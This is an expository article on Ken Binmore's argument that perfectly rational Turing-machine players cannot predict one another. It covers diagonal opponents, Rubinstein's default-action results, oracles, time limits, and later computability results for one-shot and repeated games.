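# Binmore's argument that perfectly rational machine players cannot predict one another

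## Binmore's papers and the model of players as machines

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each player gets depends partly on what the others do. Most of it assumes that the players are perfectly rational. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987–88), the economist Ken Binmore, then at the London School of Economics, asked what such a player would be like as a computing machine. He concluded that perfect rationality is impossible, because a machine that is itself one of the players cannot predict its opponents perfectly. The article appeared in two parts in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*.

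Binmore opened Part I by complaining that the foundations of game theory were in a confusing state, though the theory had proved useful in simple economic models. He could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which a player's move may reveal something to the others. In Part II (1988), he turned to the constructive side, exploring what modelling rational players as computing machines involves, for readers willing to go along with what he called "unorthodox views on game theory".

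### What the rival definitions are about

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins it if they differ. A *best reply* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against the opponent's action, so the first player's best reply to heads is heads, and the second player's is tails. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which is a best reply to the others. No pair of definite choices in matching pennies is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better to switch.

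The classical solution is a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action. Suppose the second player plays heads with probability *q*. The first player then wins with probability *q* by playing heads and 1 − *q* by playing tails. Unless *q* is exactly 1/2, one action is more likely to win, so the first player should choose it every time, and the second player should then switch to whatever beats it. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium, in which each player plays heads with probability 1/2.

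Other games have too many equilibria. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the firm already there threatens a ruinous price war. "Stay out" and "fight any newcomer" are best replies to each other, since the established firm never has to fight if the newcomer stays out. But if the newcomer did enter, fighting would hurt the established firm too, and it would presumably reconsider. Reinhard Selten, Roger Myerson, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, all of whom Binmore cites, proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium for such cases, but these do not always agree. Much depends on what a player should conclude about an opponent who has just done something that a rational player would not do. A theory with no account of how players reason gives little basis for deciding this.

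### The unlucky Bridge expert

Binmore's case for modelling the reasoning itself starts with a player's need to cope with opponents who may reason differently. In a passage that Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) quote in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argued that without this ability, the theory's rational player may end up like the "unlucky" Bridge expert, who usually loses but explains that his play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. Binmore thought rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit bad play.

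In matching pennies, for example, a first player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even one who always plays heads. A first player who recognized this opponent's habit would win every round.

To exploit an opponent's mistake, a player must work out what that opponent will do, and this requires some description of how opponents think, including bad players. Binmore later said in a lecture on the foundations of game theory that "it is necessary to model the way players think", as Eddie Dekel quoted him in a published discussion of the lecture.

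### Players with numbers on their foreheads

Binmore modelled players as *Turing machines*. A Turing machine, introduced by Alan Turing in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. It works on an endless tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At every step, the machine writes a symbol in the current cell, moves along the tape and enters a new internal state, following a fixed, finite table of rules. Which rule applies depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol in the current cell. When the machine reaches a stopping state, it has *halted*, and what it has left on the tape is its answer. Some machines never halt, such as one that goes through the odd numbers in order until it finds one divisible by two.

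Almost everyone in the field accepts that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could write down as definite steps. Modelling a player as a Turing machine therefore restricts it very little, since it only has to decide by following a procedure. The player has all the time and memory it could need, so slow hardware can't explain any of its failures.

Because the table of rules is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols and turn the string into a whole number, the machine's *Gödel number* (after the logician Kurt Gödel). Any text file is a number of this kind if one reads its bytes as digits. Turing also showed that there is a *universal machine*, which carries out any program on any input step by step and halts if and only if the program would.

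Binmore supposed that the players exchange Gödel numbers before the game begins. Each machine receives the other's number as its input, computes for as long as it needs, and produces a move. For machines *A* and *B*, *A*(*B*) is the move *A* produces on reading *B*'s number, and *B*(*A*) is the move *B* produces on reading *A*'s. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Binmore with a version in which the players have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

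Howard, who was also at the London School of Economics, saw how this changes the theory. Game theorists usually assume that the players know one another to be rational, but this means little until "rational" is defined, and the theory was supposed to provide that definition. Binmore's set-up replaces this with the definite assumption that the players know one another's programs, so nothing about an opponent is hidden.

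### How a program can contain its own text

To find out what *B* will do, *A* has to run *B* on the input *B* will actually receive, which is *A*'s own Gödel number. So *A* needs its own complete text, which the exchange does not obviously supply. At first sight no program can hold that text, since a text with a full copy of itself inside it would have to be longer than itself.

The way round this is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as material to copy. It works in plain English:

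> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the sentence's instruction writes out that same sentence. Howard used the same device in a working 37-line BASIC program that reads another program and reports whether the two are identical. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 store those instructions as data, and the last is END.

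Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* generalizes the trick. For any computation on a program's full text, some program performs that computation on its own text. Let *f*(*x*, *y*) be any computation that takes a program text *x* and an input *y*. Then some program *e* satisfies *e*(*y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*) for every *y*.

The proof is short. For any program text *p*, let *S*(*p*) be the text of a program that, on input *y*, runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *y*). Getting from *p* to *S*(*p*) is a matter of editing, so a machine can do it. Now let *q* be the program that takes a pair (*x*, *y*) and computes *f*(*S*(*x*), *y*), and let *e* be *S*(*q*). Then

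*e*(*y*) = *q*(*q*, *y*) = *f*(*S*(*q*), *y*) = *f*(*e*, *y*).

The doubled *q* in the second expression plays the part of the English words and their quotation.

This theorem lets *A* use its own Gödel number whenever it needs to. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that the theorem even lets two programs have access to each other's source code without first exchanging it. So self-reference alone does not prevent a machine from predicting its opponent.

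### The claim, and the loop behind it

Fallenstein and her colleagues quote a passage in which Binmore argued that a perfectly rational machine ought "presumably" to be able to predict the opposing machines perfectly, since it is familiar with every detail of their design. A universal machine can do this, he held, but no machine can predict its opponents' moves "perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". In this sense, he called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal".

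Binmore's claim is limited to perfectly rational machines. He did not say that machines play badly or that opponents are unpredictable in general, since a machine that plays heads whatever it reads is easy to predict. The word "presumably" marks an assumption that a rational player can predict its opponent. A critic could question that assumption for games in which a player can choose well without knowing what the opponent will do.

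A referee outside the game can predict the moves of two players that both halt. The referee is a universal machine that has both players' Gödel numbers. It runs *A* on *B*'s number and *B* on *A*'s number, which gives it both moves before anyone has played. Nobody reads the referee's program, so its predictions can't affect the game. But if *B* runs forever, so does the referee's copy of *B*, and the referee never reports that no move is coming.

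Suppose *A* is the predictor. Its program runs *B* on *A*'s own number and plays a best reply to the resulting move. This works against the machine that always plays heads. But suppose *B* has the same kind of program, with the names exchanged. Then *A* begins by simulating *B*(*A*), which begins by simulating *A*(*B*), which begins by simulating *B*(*A*) again, and so on without end. Each simulation needs the result of the next one before it can continue, so neither machine ever reaches the instruction that chooses between heads and tails.

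Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, interpret Binmore's conclusion as resting on this infinite regress, which has become a standard starting point for later work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the same regress. The classical solution is to assume that the players will settle on a Nash equilibrium, but the paper objects that it is unclear why they should learn to play any particular one.

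A time limit does not solve the predictors' problem either. Howard required every program in his version to answer within a fixed time or number of steps, which stops the loop, but a simulation that runs out of time produces no prediction.

Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory with John von Neumann, described the puzzle in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, before the Turing machine was conceived. His example was a chase from Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and his enemy Professor Moriarty is following on a faster one. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go through to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on, and Moriarty can work that out as well. Morgenstern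 held that only an arbitrary decision ends this reasoning, however clever either man is. Koppl and Rosser (2002) took the title of their article on the subject, *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, from a line of Moriarty's.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern treated Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes as a game similar to matching pennies and solved it with mixed strategies. With the payoffs they chose, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60 percent and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with the same probability. Binmore's machines, as Fallenstein and colleagues model them, cannot randomize in this way because an ordinary Turing machine always makes the same move on the same input. His version is also harsher because the regress remains even though his players have all the information there is, whereas Holmes and Moriarty have to guess at each other's minds.

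The regress argument has a gap, though, because it rules out only one method of prediction, which is to run the opponent's program and wait. A cleverer machine might find a shortcut. Howard's self-recognising program shows that reading a program can sometimes replace running it, since it identifies its twin by comparing the two texts line by line.

For matching pennies, Fallenstein and colleagues give an argument that also applies to shortcuts. Suppose that both machines predict correctly, by whatever means, and that both play best replies. If the first player plays heads, the second foresees it and plays tails; the first foresees that and plays tails, which is a contradiction. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so two such machines cannot play each other in this game. The argument doesn't settle which of the two must fail, and it leaves open whether one excellent predictor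 could exist if it never met its equal. Ruling that out requires building, for each would-be predictor, an opponent that it gets wrong.

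## How to prove that no machine predicts every opponent

The proof gives the opponent a copy of the predictor, so the opponent can compute the prediction about itself and then do something else.

Let *A* be a player in matching pennies, and let *P* be the part of *A*'s program that makes predictions. Given the Gödel number of an opponent *x*, *P* outputs heads or tails. The prediction is correct if it equals *x*(*A*), the move *x* makes on reading *A*'s number. Suppose *P* is *total*, meaning it halts with a legal answer on every input. The following steps produce an opponent *D* whose move *P* predicts incorrectly.

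1. Take the computation that runs *P* on a program text and then reverses the answer, giving tails for heads and heads for tails.
2. By the recursion theorem, some program *D* performs this computation on its own text. *D* ignores the number it reads and outputs the opposite of *P*(*D*).
3. Since *P* is total, *P*(*D*) arrives after finitely many steps. So *D* halts and makes a legal move.
4. That move, *D*(*A*), is the opposite of *P*(*D*). A correct prediction would equal *D*(*A*), so *P* is wrong about *D*.

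*D* is a *diagonal opponent*, a machine that works out what another machine will say or do about it and then acts so that the other machine is wrong.

Suppose *A* is the first player, who wins if the coins match, so *A* plays whatever *P* predicts. If *P*(*D*) is heads, *A* plays heads, *D* plays tails, and *A* loses its dollar. If *P*(*D*) is tails, *A* plays tails, *D* plays heads, and *A* loses again. *A* also loses as the second player, who wins if the coins differ, because *A* and *D* then both play the opposite of the prediction and the coins match. In other games, *D* might lose money by not doing what *P* predicts, but *P* would still be wrong.

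The four steps do not depend on how *P* reaches its answers. *P* could run *D*, compare texts line by line, or search for a mathematical proof about what *D* will do. The argument therefore also covers the shortcuts that the regress argument did not rule out.

### Every predictor has its own nemesis

*D* ignores its input, so it behaves exactly like a machine that always plays heads or one that always plays tails. A programmer who ran *D* once could add a line to *P* giving the right answer for *D*. But this would turn *P* into a new predictor *P*′, and applying the same four steps to *P*′ would produce a new opponent *D*′.

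Every total predictor gets some opponent wrong, which is different from saying that one opponent defeats every predictor. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, makes the same distinction for financial markets. For any total trading program that outputs exact positions, Svozil constructs a price rule that runs the program on the prices so far and moves the price against it. Suppose the program holds one share for a day, bets on a fall the next day and then stays out. With moves of 10 percent, the prices run 100, 90, 99, 108.9, and the program loses 10 and then 9. But a second trader who has the text of this price rule can compute each price in advance and profit every day.

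Repeated play lets a player adapt to its opponent. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, analysed endless matching pennies between total machines that see only the results of earlier rounds. Each player may pick its machine at random, with any probabilities. Whatever probabilities the second player chooses, some finite list of machines covers all but a tiny fraction of the total probability. The first player can store that list and imitate the machines on it in order, moving to the next after each loss. If the second player's machine is on the list, the first player wins all but finitely many rounds.

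The second player can use the same trick with its moves reversed. So whatever fixed strategy one player uses, the other has a reply that wins almost every round, and this version of the game has no Nash equilibrium. The usual equilibrium of endless fair coin tosses isn't available because it requires choosing among all infinite sequences of heads and tails, most of which no Turing machine can produce.

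### Predictors that may never answer

The four steps require *P* to be total. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) gives informal results that show how much depends on this requirement.

One of them (his Result 3) is positive. There is a machine *R* that, for any opponent, gives the same answer as the opponent gives on reading *R*'s number, if the opponent gives one. In Rubinstein's construction, *R* finds its own number by searching a list of all possible machines for itself, then runs the opponent on that number. If the opponent never halts, neither does *R*. So *R* never makes a false prediction, though it sometimes makes none.

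His Result 5 seems to contradict this, because it describes a machine *E* that no machine ever predicts correctly. *E* reads its opponent's program, runs it on *E*'s own number, waits for the answer and outputs a different one. *D* had a single predictor built into it, but *E* reads whichever predictor it meets, so the same *E* works against all of them.

When *R* tries to predict *E*, it never answers. If it did, *E* would halt with a different answer, making the prediction false, and *R* never makes a false prediction. Instead, *R* runs *E*, which runs *R*, and so on, so neither machine halts. The two results are compatible because *E* contradicts a prediction only if it receives one.

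Result 4 shows that *R* cannot always check first whether an answer is coming, though such a check would help. Suppose a total machine *H* could tell, for every opponent, whether that opponent halts on reading *H*'s number. We could then build an opponent that runs *H* on the opponent's own number, loops forever if *H* answers "halts", and stops if *H* answers "never halts", so *H* would be wrong about this opponent whichever answer it gave. (In Rubinstein's wording, the opponent runs *H* on the number it has just received, but the contradiction requires it to run *H* on its own number.) This is Turing's proof that no machine can decide in general whether programs halt, restated as a game.

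The philosopher Michael Scriven had earlier used a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that humans are unpredictable by nature. Lewis and Richardson's refutation of his argument, as Brand and Dowe note, depends on the halting problem without naming it.

The impossibility therefore concerns machines that must always answer. Players must, since the game needs a move from everyone, and Rubinstein has to assign a default action to any machine that fails to produce one. An outside observer has more freedom. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that arguments of this kind don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, provided she doesn't tell him the prediction beforehand. In Binmore's game, Alice has in effect told him, because Bob has read the program that produces her predictions.

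### Giving the machines an oracle

Suppose we make *A* more powerful than any computer by giving it a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary Turing machine halts on any given input. Before running an opponent, *A* uses the oracle to check whether the opponent will halt on *A*'s number. If so, *A* runs the opponent until it produces a move. If not, *A* reports that no move is coming. *A* can now predict every ordinary machine and always gives an answer.

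If *D* is an ordinary machine, it can't defeat *P*, because it can't carry out the steps in which *P* consults the oracle. But Fallenstein and colleagues observe that a halting oracle does not in general allow a machine to predict another machine with an oracle. If *D* has the same oracle, it can run *P*, oracle questions included, and reverse the answer as before. *A* can't use the oracle to detect this, because the oracle answers questions only about ordinary machines.

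A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that have a halting oracle, but *D* could have the stronger oracle too. The players' power makes no difference as long as they are equally powerful. *Reflective oracles*, which randomise some of their answers, avoid the contradiction by providing less information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a proof that they provide too little information for any machine to use them as halting oracles.

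### Coin tosses, Holmes and Moriarty

Classical game theory would have the players toss coins. Nobody can read the result of a future toss in a program's text, so any predictor facing an opponent that tosses a fair coin is right half the time on average.

An opponent that can't predict a program's move may still predict the probability of each move, and choose accordingly. If the program tosses at most ten coins before moving, anyone can run it on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and count how often it plays heads.

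Koppl and Rosser gave a version of the impossibility theorem for this case, using Morgenstern's story of Holmes and Moriarty. Their machines output rational numbers, which serve as the probabilities of going to Dover, and they concluded that no machine can give a best reply to every opponent. Their proof starts from a supposed best replier *h* and moves to a second machine *k*. This step needs checking, because an opponent that reads programs may treat *h* and *k* differently even if the two would always output the same numbers. Howard's self-recognising program is such an opponent. He points out that it would not recognise a copy of itself with a few extra spaces in one line. We therefore can't infer how an opponent responds to *k* from how it responds to *h*, unless the proof gives a reason why it should treat them alike.

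A direct proof starts with any total machine *h* that plays for Holmes and outputs his probability of going to Dover as a rational number. It then constructs a machine *m* for Moriarty. This machine obtains its own text, runs *h* on that text and gets *p*, the probability that Holmes will go to Dover when he faces *m*. If *p* is at least 1/2, *m* sends Moriarty to Dover with certainty. Otherwise, it sends him to Canterbury.

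Holmes wants to be wherever Moriarty is not. If Moriarty is at Dover, Holmes's only best reply is *p* = 0, but *p* is at least 1/2. If Moriarty is at Canterbury, the only best reply is *p* = 1, but *p* is below 1/2. So *h* never gives a best reply to *m*. Since *h* could be any total machine with rational outputs, no such machine gives a best reply to every opponent.

The proof doesn't require Moriarty to play well, but with von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs he can. Dover and Canterbury are equally good for him when Holmes goes to Dover with probability 2/5, and Dover is better when the probability is higher. If *m* uses 2/5 as its threshold instead of 1/2, its choice is always a best reply to Holmes's probability, which is still never a best reply to *m*'s choice.

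The proof assumes that *p* is a rational number when *m* compares it with 1/2. A machine can always compare two fractions, but it might never finish if *h* supplied only a series of better and better approximations, because if *p* were exactly 1/2, no approximation would settle whether it was slightly below. Svozil faces the same problem with traders whose positions arrive as approximations, and shows that a computable price path can still deny them any overall profit. The proof for Holmes still works if *m* obtains an approximation of *p* to within 0.1 and chooses Dover when that approximation is at least 1/2. Then *p* is at least 0.4 whenever Moriarty goes to Dover and below 0.6 whenever he goes to Canterbury, so it is still never a best reply.

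Randomising is still useful as a defence. In matching pennies, an opponent gains nothing from reading the program of a player that tosses a fair coin. But that player can't exploit an opponent's bad play, which Binmore wanted a rational player to do.

### Limits on computing time

The argument so far assumes that every machine has unlimited time. Real programs have limited time, which weakens the diagonal opponent *D*, because *D* has to do everything that *P* does and then reverse the answer. If *P* takes an hour and each opponent has only a minute, *D* can't finish its computation.

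A predictor with more time than its opponents may therefore predict all of them. Howard imagined "superior" programs on fast computers that always have time to work out how "inferior" programs on slow ones will play. He also considered a looser rule, under which a program may run for any length of time provided that it eventually stops. A program can then simulate its opponent for some fixed number of steps *N*, act on the forecast if the simulation produces one, and otherwise play a fixed move.

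Suppose two such programs play matching pennies, each with heads as its default move. One simulates for up to a thousand steps and the other for up to a billion. The thousand-step program stops before its simulation of the opponent has finished, so it plays heads. The billion-step program has time to simulate this whole process, so it predicts heads and makes the winning move. It would lose in the same way to a program with a large enough *N*. Howard concluded that, however complicated a program is, another one can forecast its moves, and that there is "no godlike program superior to all others".

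If both programs simulate for the same number of steps, both give up and play heads, so the first player wins without predicting anything. Winning also doesn't always take more computing power than the opponent has. In Svozil's example, a trader that always holds shares beats a market that always rises.

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, found a different problem with equal power. In their model, each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats the same block, and a player's computing power is the length of its block. Players must use their full power, and each one's payoff is its average per round. Li and Deng say the players reach equilibrium if, as both powers grow without limit, the most that either could gain by switching sequences shrinks to zero.

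The worked example is matching pennies, in which a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the first player wins if the coins match. Suppose the first player repeats heads, tails and the second repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every move in one block meets every move in the other exactly once, and each player wins three times. The first player would win four of the six rounds by always playing tails, a gain of 1/6 per round. With longer blocks of slightly different lengths, the players can get closer to an even mix of heads and tails, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

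If the blocks have the same length, each move in one block is always played against the same move in the other. One of the players wins at most half the rounds, and it could switch to a block that wins all of them. It would gain at least 1/2, however long the blocks are. Li and Deng proved that players whose powers are almost equal can reach equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their powers always differ.

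They use the word "trade" in their title loosely, to mean the constant changes of strategy that they expect when there is no equilibrium. Nobody in the model buys or sells anything. The theorem is not a version of Binmore's claim, because their players don't read each other's programs. The conflict behind it is similar, though, since each player could win every round by fitting its moves to the other's, but they can't both do so. The benefit of unequal power depends on the difference being small. A player whose block is twice as long as its opponent's can work out the winning reply to the shorter block, play it twice and never lose a round.

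Li and Deng then let the players use less than their full power, and matching pennies no longer has an equilibrium. Whichever player has the longer block can switch to one as short as the other's and win every round. If it was winning less than two thirds of the rounds, the switch gains it more than 1/3 per round. If it was winning two thirds or more, the other player can gain at least 1/3 per round by reversing all its own moves.

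## How to tell whether a game allows a perfectly rational machine

In some games, a perfectly rational player doesn't need to predict its opponent, although Binmore assumed that it could. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is a *dominant action* because it gives a player more whatever the other does. A machine that defects without reading anything therefore makes a best reply to every opponent without predicting any of them.

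A machine can play rationally despite the impossibility of perfect prediction, but only if the player has a *universal best replier*, a machine whose action is a best reply against every possible opposing machine. The opposing machines include badly designed ones, so a universal best replier would meet Binmore's demand that a rational player exploit bad play.

### What happens if a machine never answers

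Rubinstein gives each player a *default action*, which counts as the player's choice if its machine never stops or gives an answer that isn't an available action. He calls this assumption arbitrary. The usual description of a game lists the players, their actions and their payoffs, but not what happens to a player who is still thinking when it is time to act.

One of Binmore's examples is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple choose separately between two evenings out, *a* and *b*. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If both choose *a*, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose *b*, these payoffs are reversed. If both defaults are *b*, Rubinstein's machine *R*, which runs its opponent on *R*'s own number and copies the answer, is a universal best replier for either player. When the opponent answers *a* or *b*, *R* makes the same choice. When the opponent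 never answers, *R* never answers either, and the defaults put both players at *b*, where neither would want to switch.

The same idea works in any two-player game whose default actions form a Nash equilibrium. Each player's machine simulates the opponent's machine, with its own number as the opponent's input, and looks up a best reply to the result. If the simulation never ends, both players take their defaults, which are best replies to each other. This happens when two such machines meet, because each simulates the other without end. The same regress stopped Binmore's predictors, but here both players still act correctly because they have defaults.

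Rubinstein states this result for both players together. The construction for one player requires only that this player's default be a best reply to the opponent's default, which is half of Rubinstein's condition.

### A game in which player 1 has no such machine

In Rubinstein's next example, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell, and each player's default is *b*.

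| | Column *a* | Column *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Row *a* | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Row *b* | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Row *c* | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |

Player 1's best reply to *a* is *a*, and the best reply to *b* is *c*. The default is never a best reply, because row *a* pays player 1 more than row *b* in both columns. So a universal best replier for player 1 would have to answer every opponent, including those that never halt.

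An opponent can exploit this by running player 1's machine on the opponent's own number and waiting for the output. If the output is *a*, the opponent plays *b*, and player 1 gets 1 when *c* would have given 2. If the output is *c*, the opponent plays *a*, and player 1 gets 0 when *a* would have given 3. If the machine outputs *b* or never produces an output, player 1 ends up with *b*, which is not a best reply to either column. Player 1 therefore has no universal best replier.

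A similar argument gives a complete test for two-player games with finitely many actions and machines that don't toss coins. A player has a universal best replier if and only if at least one of these holds:

- the player's default is a best reply to the opponent's default;
- some action is a best reply to everything the opponent can do.

Either condition is enough, as we have seen. To see why at least one is necessary, suppose that both fail, and take any machine the player might use. Consider an opponent that runs this machine on the opponent's own number. If the machine gives no legal answer, the opponent gives none either, and the player is left with a default that is not a best reply. If the machine answers with an action, the opponent chooses an action to which that answer is not a best reply. Such an action always exists because the second condition fails.

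In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, if one default is *a* and the other is *b*, neither player has a universal best replier. If the rules allow only total machines, the defaults never apply, and only the second condition can help.

### Who wins at matching pennies

Suppose that two machines play matching pennies and that both defaults are heads. The first player, who wins if the coins match, has a universal best replier, because heads is a best reply to heads. *R* is one, and it wins against every machine because it copies any answer the opponent gives, and if the opponent gives none, both players default to heads.

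The second player's default is not a best reply to the first player's default, and neither heads nor tails is a best reply to both of the first player's actions. So the second player has no universal best replier, and in fact every machine it could use loses to *R*.

This is consistent with the proof that every total predictor has a diagonal opponent that makes it lose, because *R* is not total. If the second player builds a diagonal opponent to reverse *R*'s answer, the two machines simulate each other forever, so both players are left with heads and the first player wins. *R* therefore makes a best reply even though it never computes its opponent's choice.

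If the second player's default is tails instead, the second player has a universal best replier, which runs the opponent and plays the opposite, and the first player has none. In each case exactly one player has a perfectly rational machine, and which player that is depends on the rule for unfinished computations. Matching pennies itself gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

### Anderlini and Canning

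A player might need one machine for many different games. The economist Luca Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He extended the result to the case where all the machines optimise, so the difficulty arises even without perverse opponents. Matching pennies with equal defaults shows how a rational opponent can cause it, since *R* always makes a best reply and still leaves the second player with no good machine.

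In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, David Canning (1992) also modelled players as algorithms that know each other's programs, but he showed that they can act rationally if their opponents use rational algorithms and the game belongs to what he calls "a natural subset of solvable games". The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

In Rubinstein's three-by-two game, player 2 does better with *a* than with *b*, whichever row player 1 chooses. The opponent that confused player 1 sometimes played *b* anyway, which reduced its own payoff. If player 1 can count on a rational opponent, it can expect *a* and reply with *a*, and both players get 3.

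Canning needs to restrict the games as well as the opponents, because in matching pennies no two definite moves are best replies to each other.

The two results are compatible. Anderlini asks for a machine that is right in every case, while Canning asks for one that is right within a specified domain of games and opponents. Canning also proved that many such domains allow rational play but each requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them, which agrees with Anderlini's conclusion.

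The restriction to rational opponents has a drawback, though. Suppose player 1 always plays *a* in the three-by-two game because a rational opponent would do so too. Like Binmore's unlucky Bridge expert, player 1 then does worse than it could against a foolish opponent. If the opponent plays *b*, player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.

A machine also cannot always check whether its opponent is rational. For example, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma might run some program *p* and then defect, with cooperation as its default if *p* never halts. If *p* halts, the opponent takes its dominant action. If *p* runs forever, the opponent cooperates, which is never a best reply. A machine that could always tell whether such opponents play rationally could therefore solve the halting problem. Canning's players have to assume that their opponents belong to the right class.

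### How much this damages the ideal of rationality

Even where a universal best replier exists, it may be a poor machine to choose. In the Battle of the Sexes with both defaults at *b*, two universal best repliers that simulate each other both play *b*, and the first player gets 1. If the first player had used a machine that always plays *a*, the second player's best replier would have played *a* too, and the first player would have got 2. A best reply takes the opponent's action as fixed, but an opponent that reads programs may act differently when it meets a different program.

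In the lecture to which Dekel replied, Binmore proposed that theorists model how players think by studying how machine players arrive at an equilibrium. Different models might suit different environments, and theorists could use each one to learn where a given definition of equilibrium makes sense. He hoped to avoid relying on merely "reasonable" or "plausible" assumptions, which had led other theorists to contradictory conclusions.

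Dekel agreed that the foundations needed more work and that machine models could help, but denied that such models could remove the need for intuition. A theorist must still decide that a certain kind of machine approximates a human decision-maker well. In his view, that judgment is no easier to justify than the assumptions of the Bayesian approach, in which players assign probabilities to what others will do, revise them as they learn more, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. He also argued that theorists could fit the existing work on simple machines into the Bayesian approach by assuming that players prefer simple strategies. He expected arguments about reasonable beliefs to be replaced by equally inconclusive arguments about reasonable models of how players adjust their play.

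The default actions give both Binmore and Dekel some support. In matching pennies, which player has a universal best replier depends on what happens when deliberation never ends. The payoffs don't specify this, so Binmore was right that the usual model leaves out something important. But Rubinstein had to choose the defaults himself, which is the kind of unsupported assumption that Dekel said would remain.

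Rubinstein doubts that the lack of an always-rational machine supports the study of *bounded rationality*, the decision-making of agents with limited abilities. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to compute and observe. This is persuasive for people and ordinary computers, which usually run out of time or memory long before undecidability matters. It is a weaker objection to Binmore, whose players have unlimited time and memory.

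### Two limits in repeated play

In a game played once, any fixed action has a best reply, and we can build a machine that always plays it. An opponent can therefore confuse a machine only by adapting to it. In many repeated games, a fixed strategy can be enough. John Nachbar and William Zame (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some strategies can be carried out by a Turing machine even though no Turing machine can play a best reply to them. Their proof covers a large class of endlessly repeated games in which later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

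Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, studied players who care only about their long-run average payoff. Their method shows how one opponent can defeat every machine without reading any of their programs. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it works as follows:

1. The opponent treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as test questions. Question *t* is about what program number *t* does when it runs on its own number.
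2. The player should cooperate in that round if the program outputs 0 and defect if it outputs anything else. If the program never halts, either move is acceptable.
3. The opponent cooperates in the other rounds for as long as the player does. Meanwhile, it keeps running the programs for longer and longer to check the player's past answers.
4. If it ever finds a wrong answer, it defects for ever.

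Each of the opponent's moves takes only a finite computation. The best reply is to answer every question correctly and cooperate in the other rounds. This gives an average payoff of 3, because the test rounds are too rare to affect the average. But no machine can do this. For any machine that tries, there is a program *k* that computes the machine's answer to question *k* and makes it wrong, by outputting 1 if the answer is to cooperate and 0 if it is to defect. The opponent eventually detects the mistake, and the player's average falls to at most 1.

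In some repeated games, a player can face a computable strategy that has a best reply but no computable one. Dargaj and Simonsen proved that this is possible if and only if the opponent has an action that keeps the player below its highest possible payoff. Matching pennies has no such action, because a player can win against either move. If the opponent's strategy is computable, a machine can work out the opponent's next move and win every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a best reply is easy to find when the game is played once, but a machine may be unable to compute one when the game is repeated, even if it knows the opponent's strategy.

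Other difficulties arise when players have to learn about each other from past moves. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied rational players who don't know each other's payoffs. These players don't have to be machines, and they may choose at random. A good prediction only has to come close to the probability of each action.

In one of their examples, the players of matching pennies win prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. Suppose for now that both care only about the current round. If one player makes a definite choice, an opponent who predicts well will expect it and make a definite choice too. But two definite choices can't both be best replies to each other. So if both players predict well, at least one must be choosing at random.

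A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails have the same expected value. If a player expects the other to play heads with probability 0.127, for instance, the two choices are equally good only if the player's values for the four prizes satisfy one exact equation. Only finitely many histories of play are possible by any given round, so there are finitely many such equations. If the values are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

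Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff shifts once by a sufficiently small random amount, and each player sees only its own payoffs. The players then learn only from the actions they observe. For almost every set of payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle close to a Nash equilibrium. That player's forecasts may be good in many rounds, but their average squared error does not shrink to zero.

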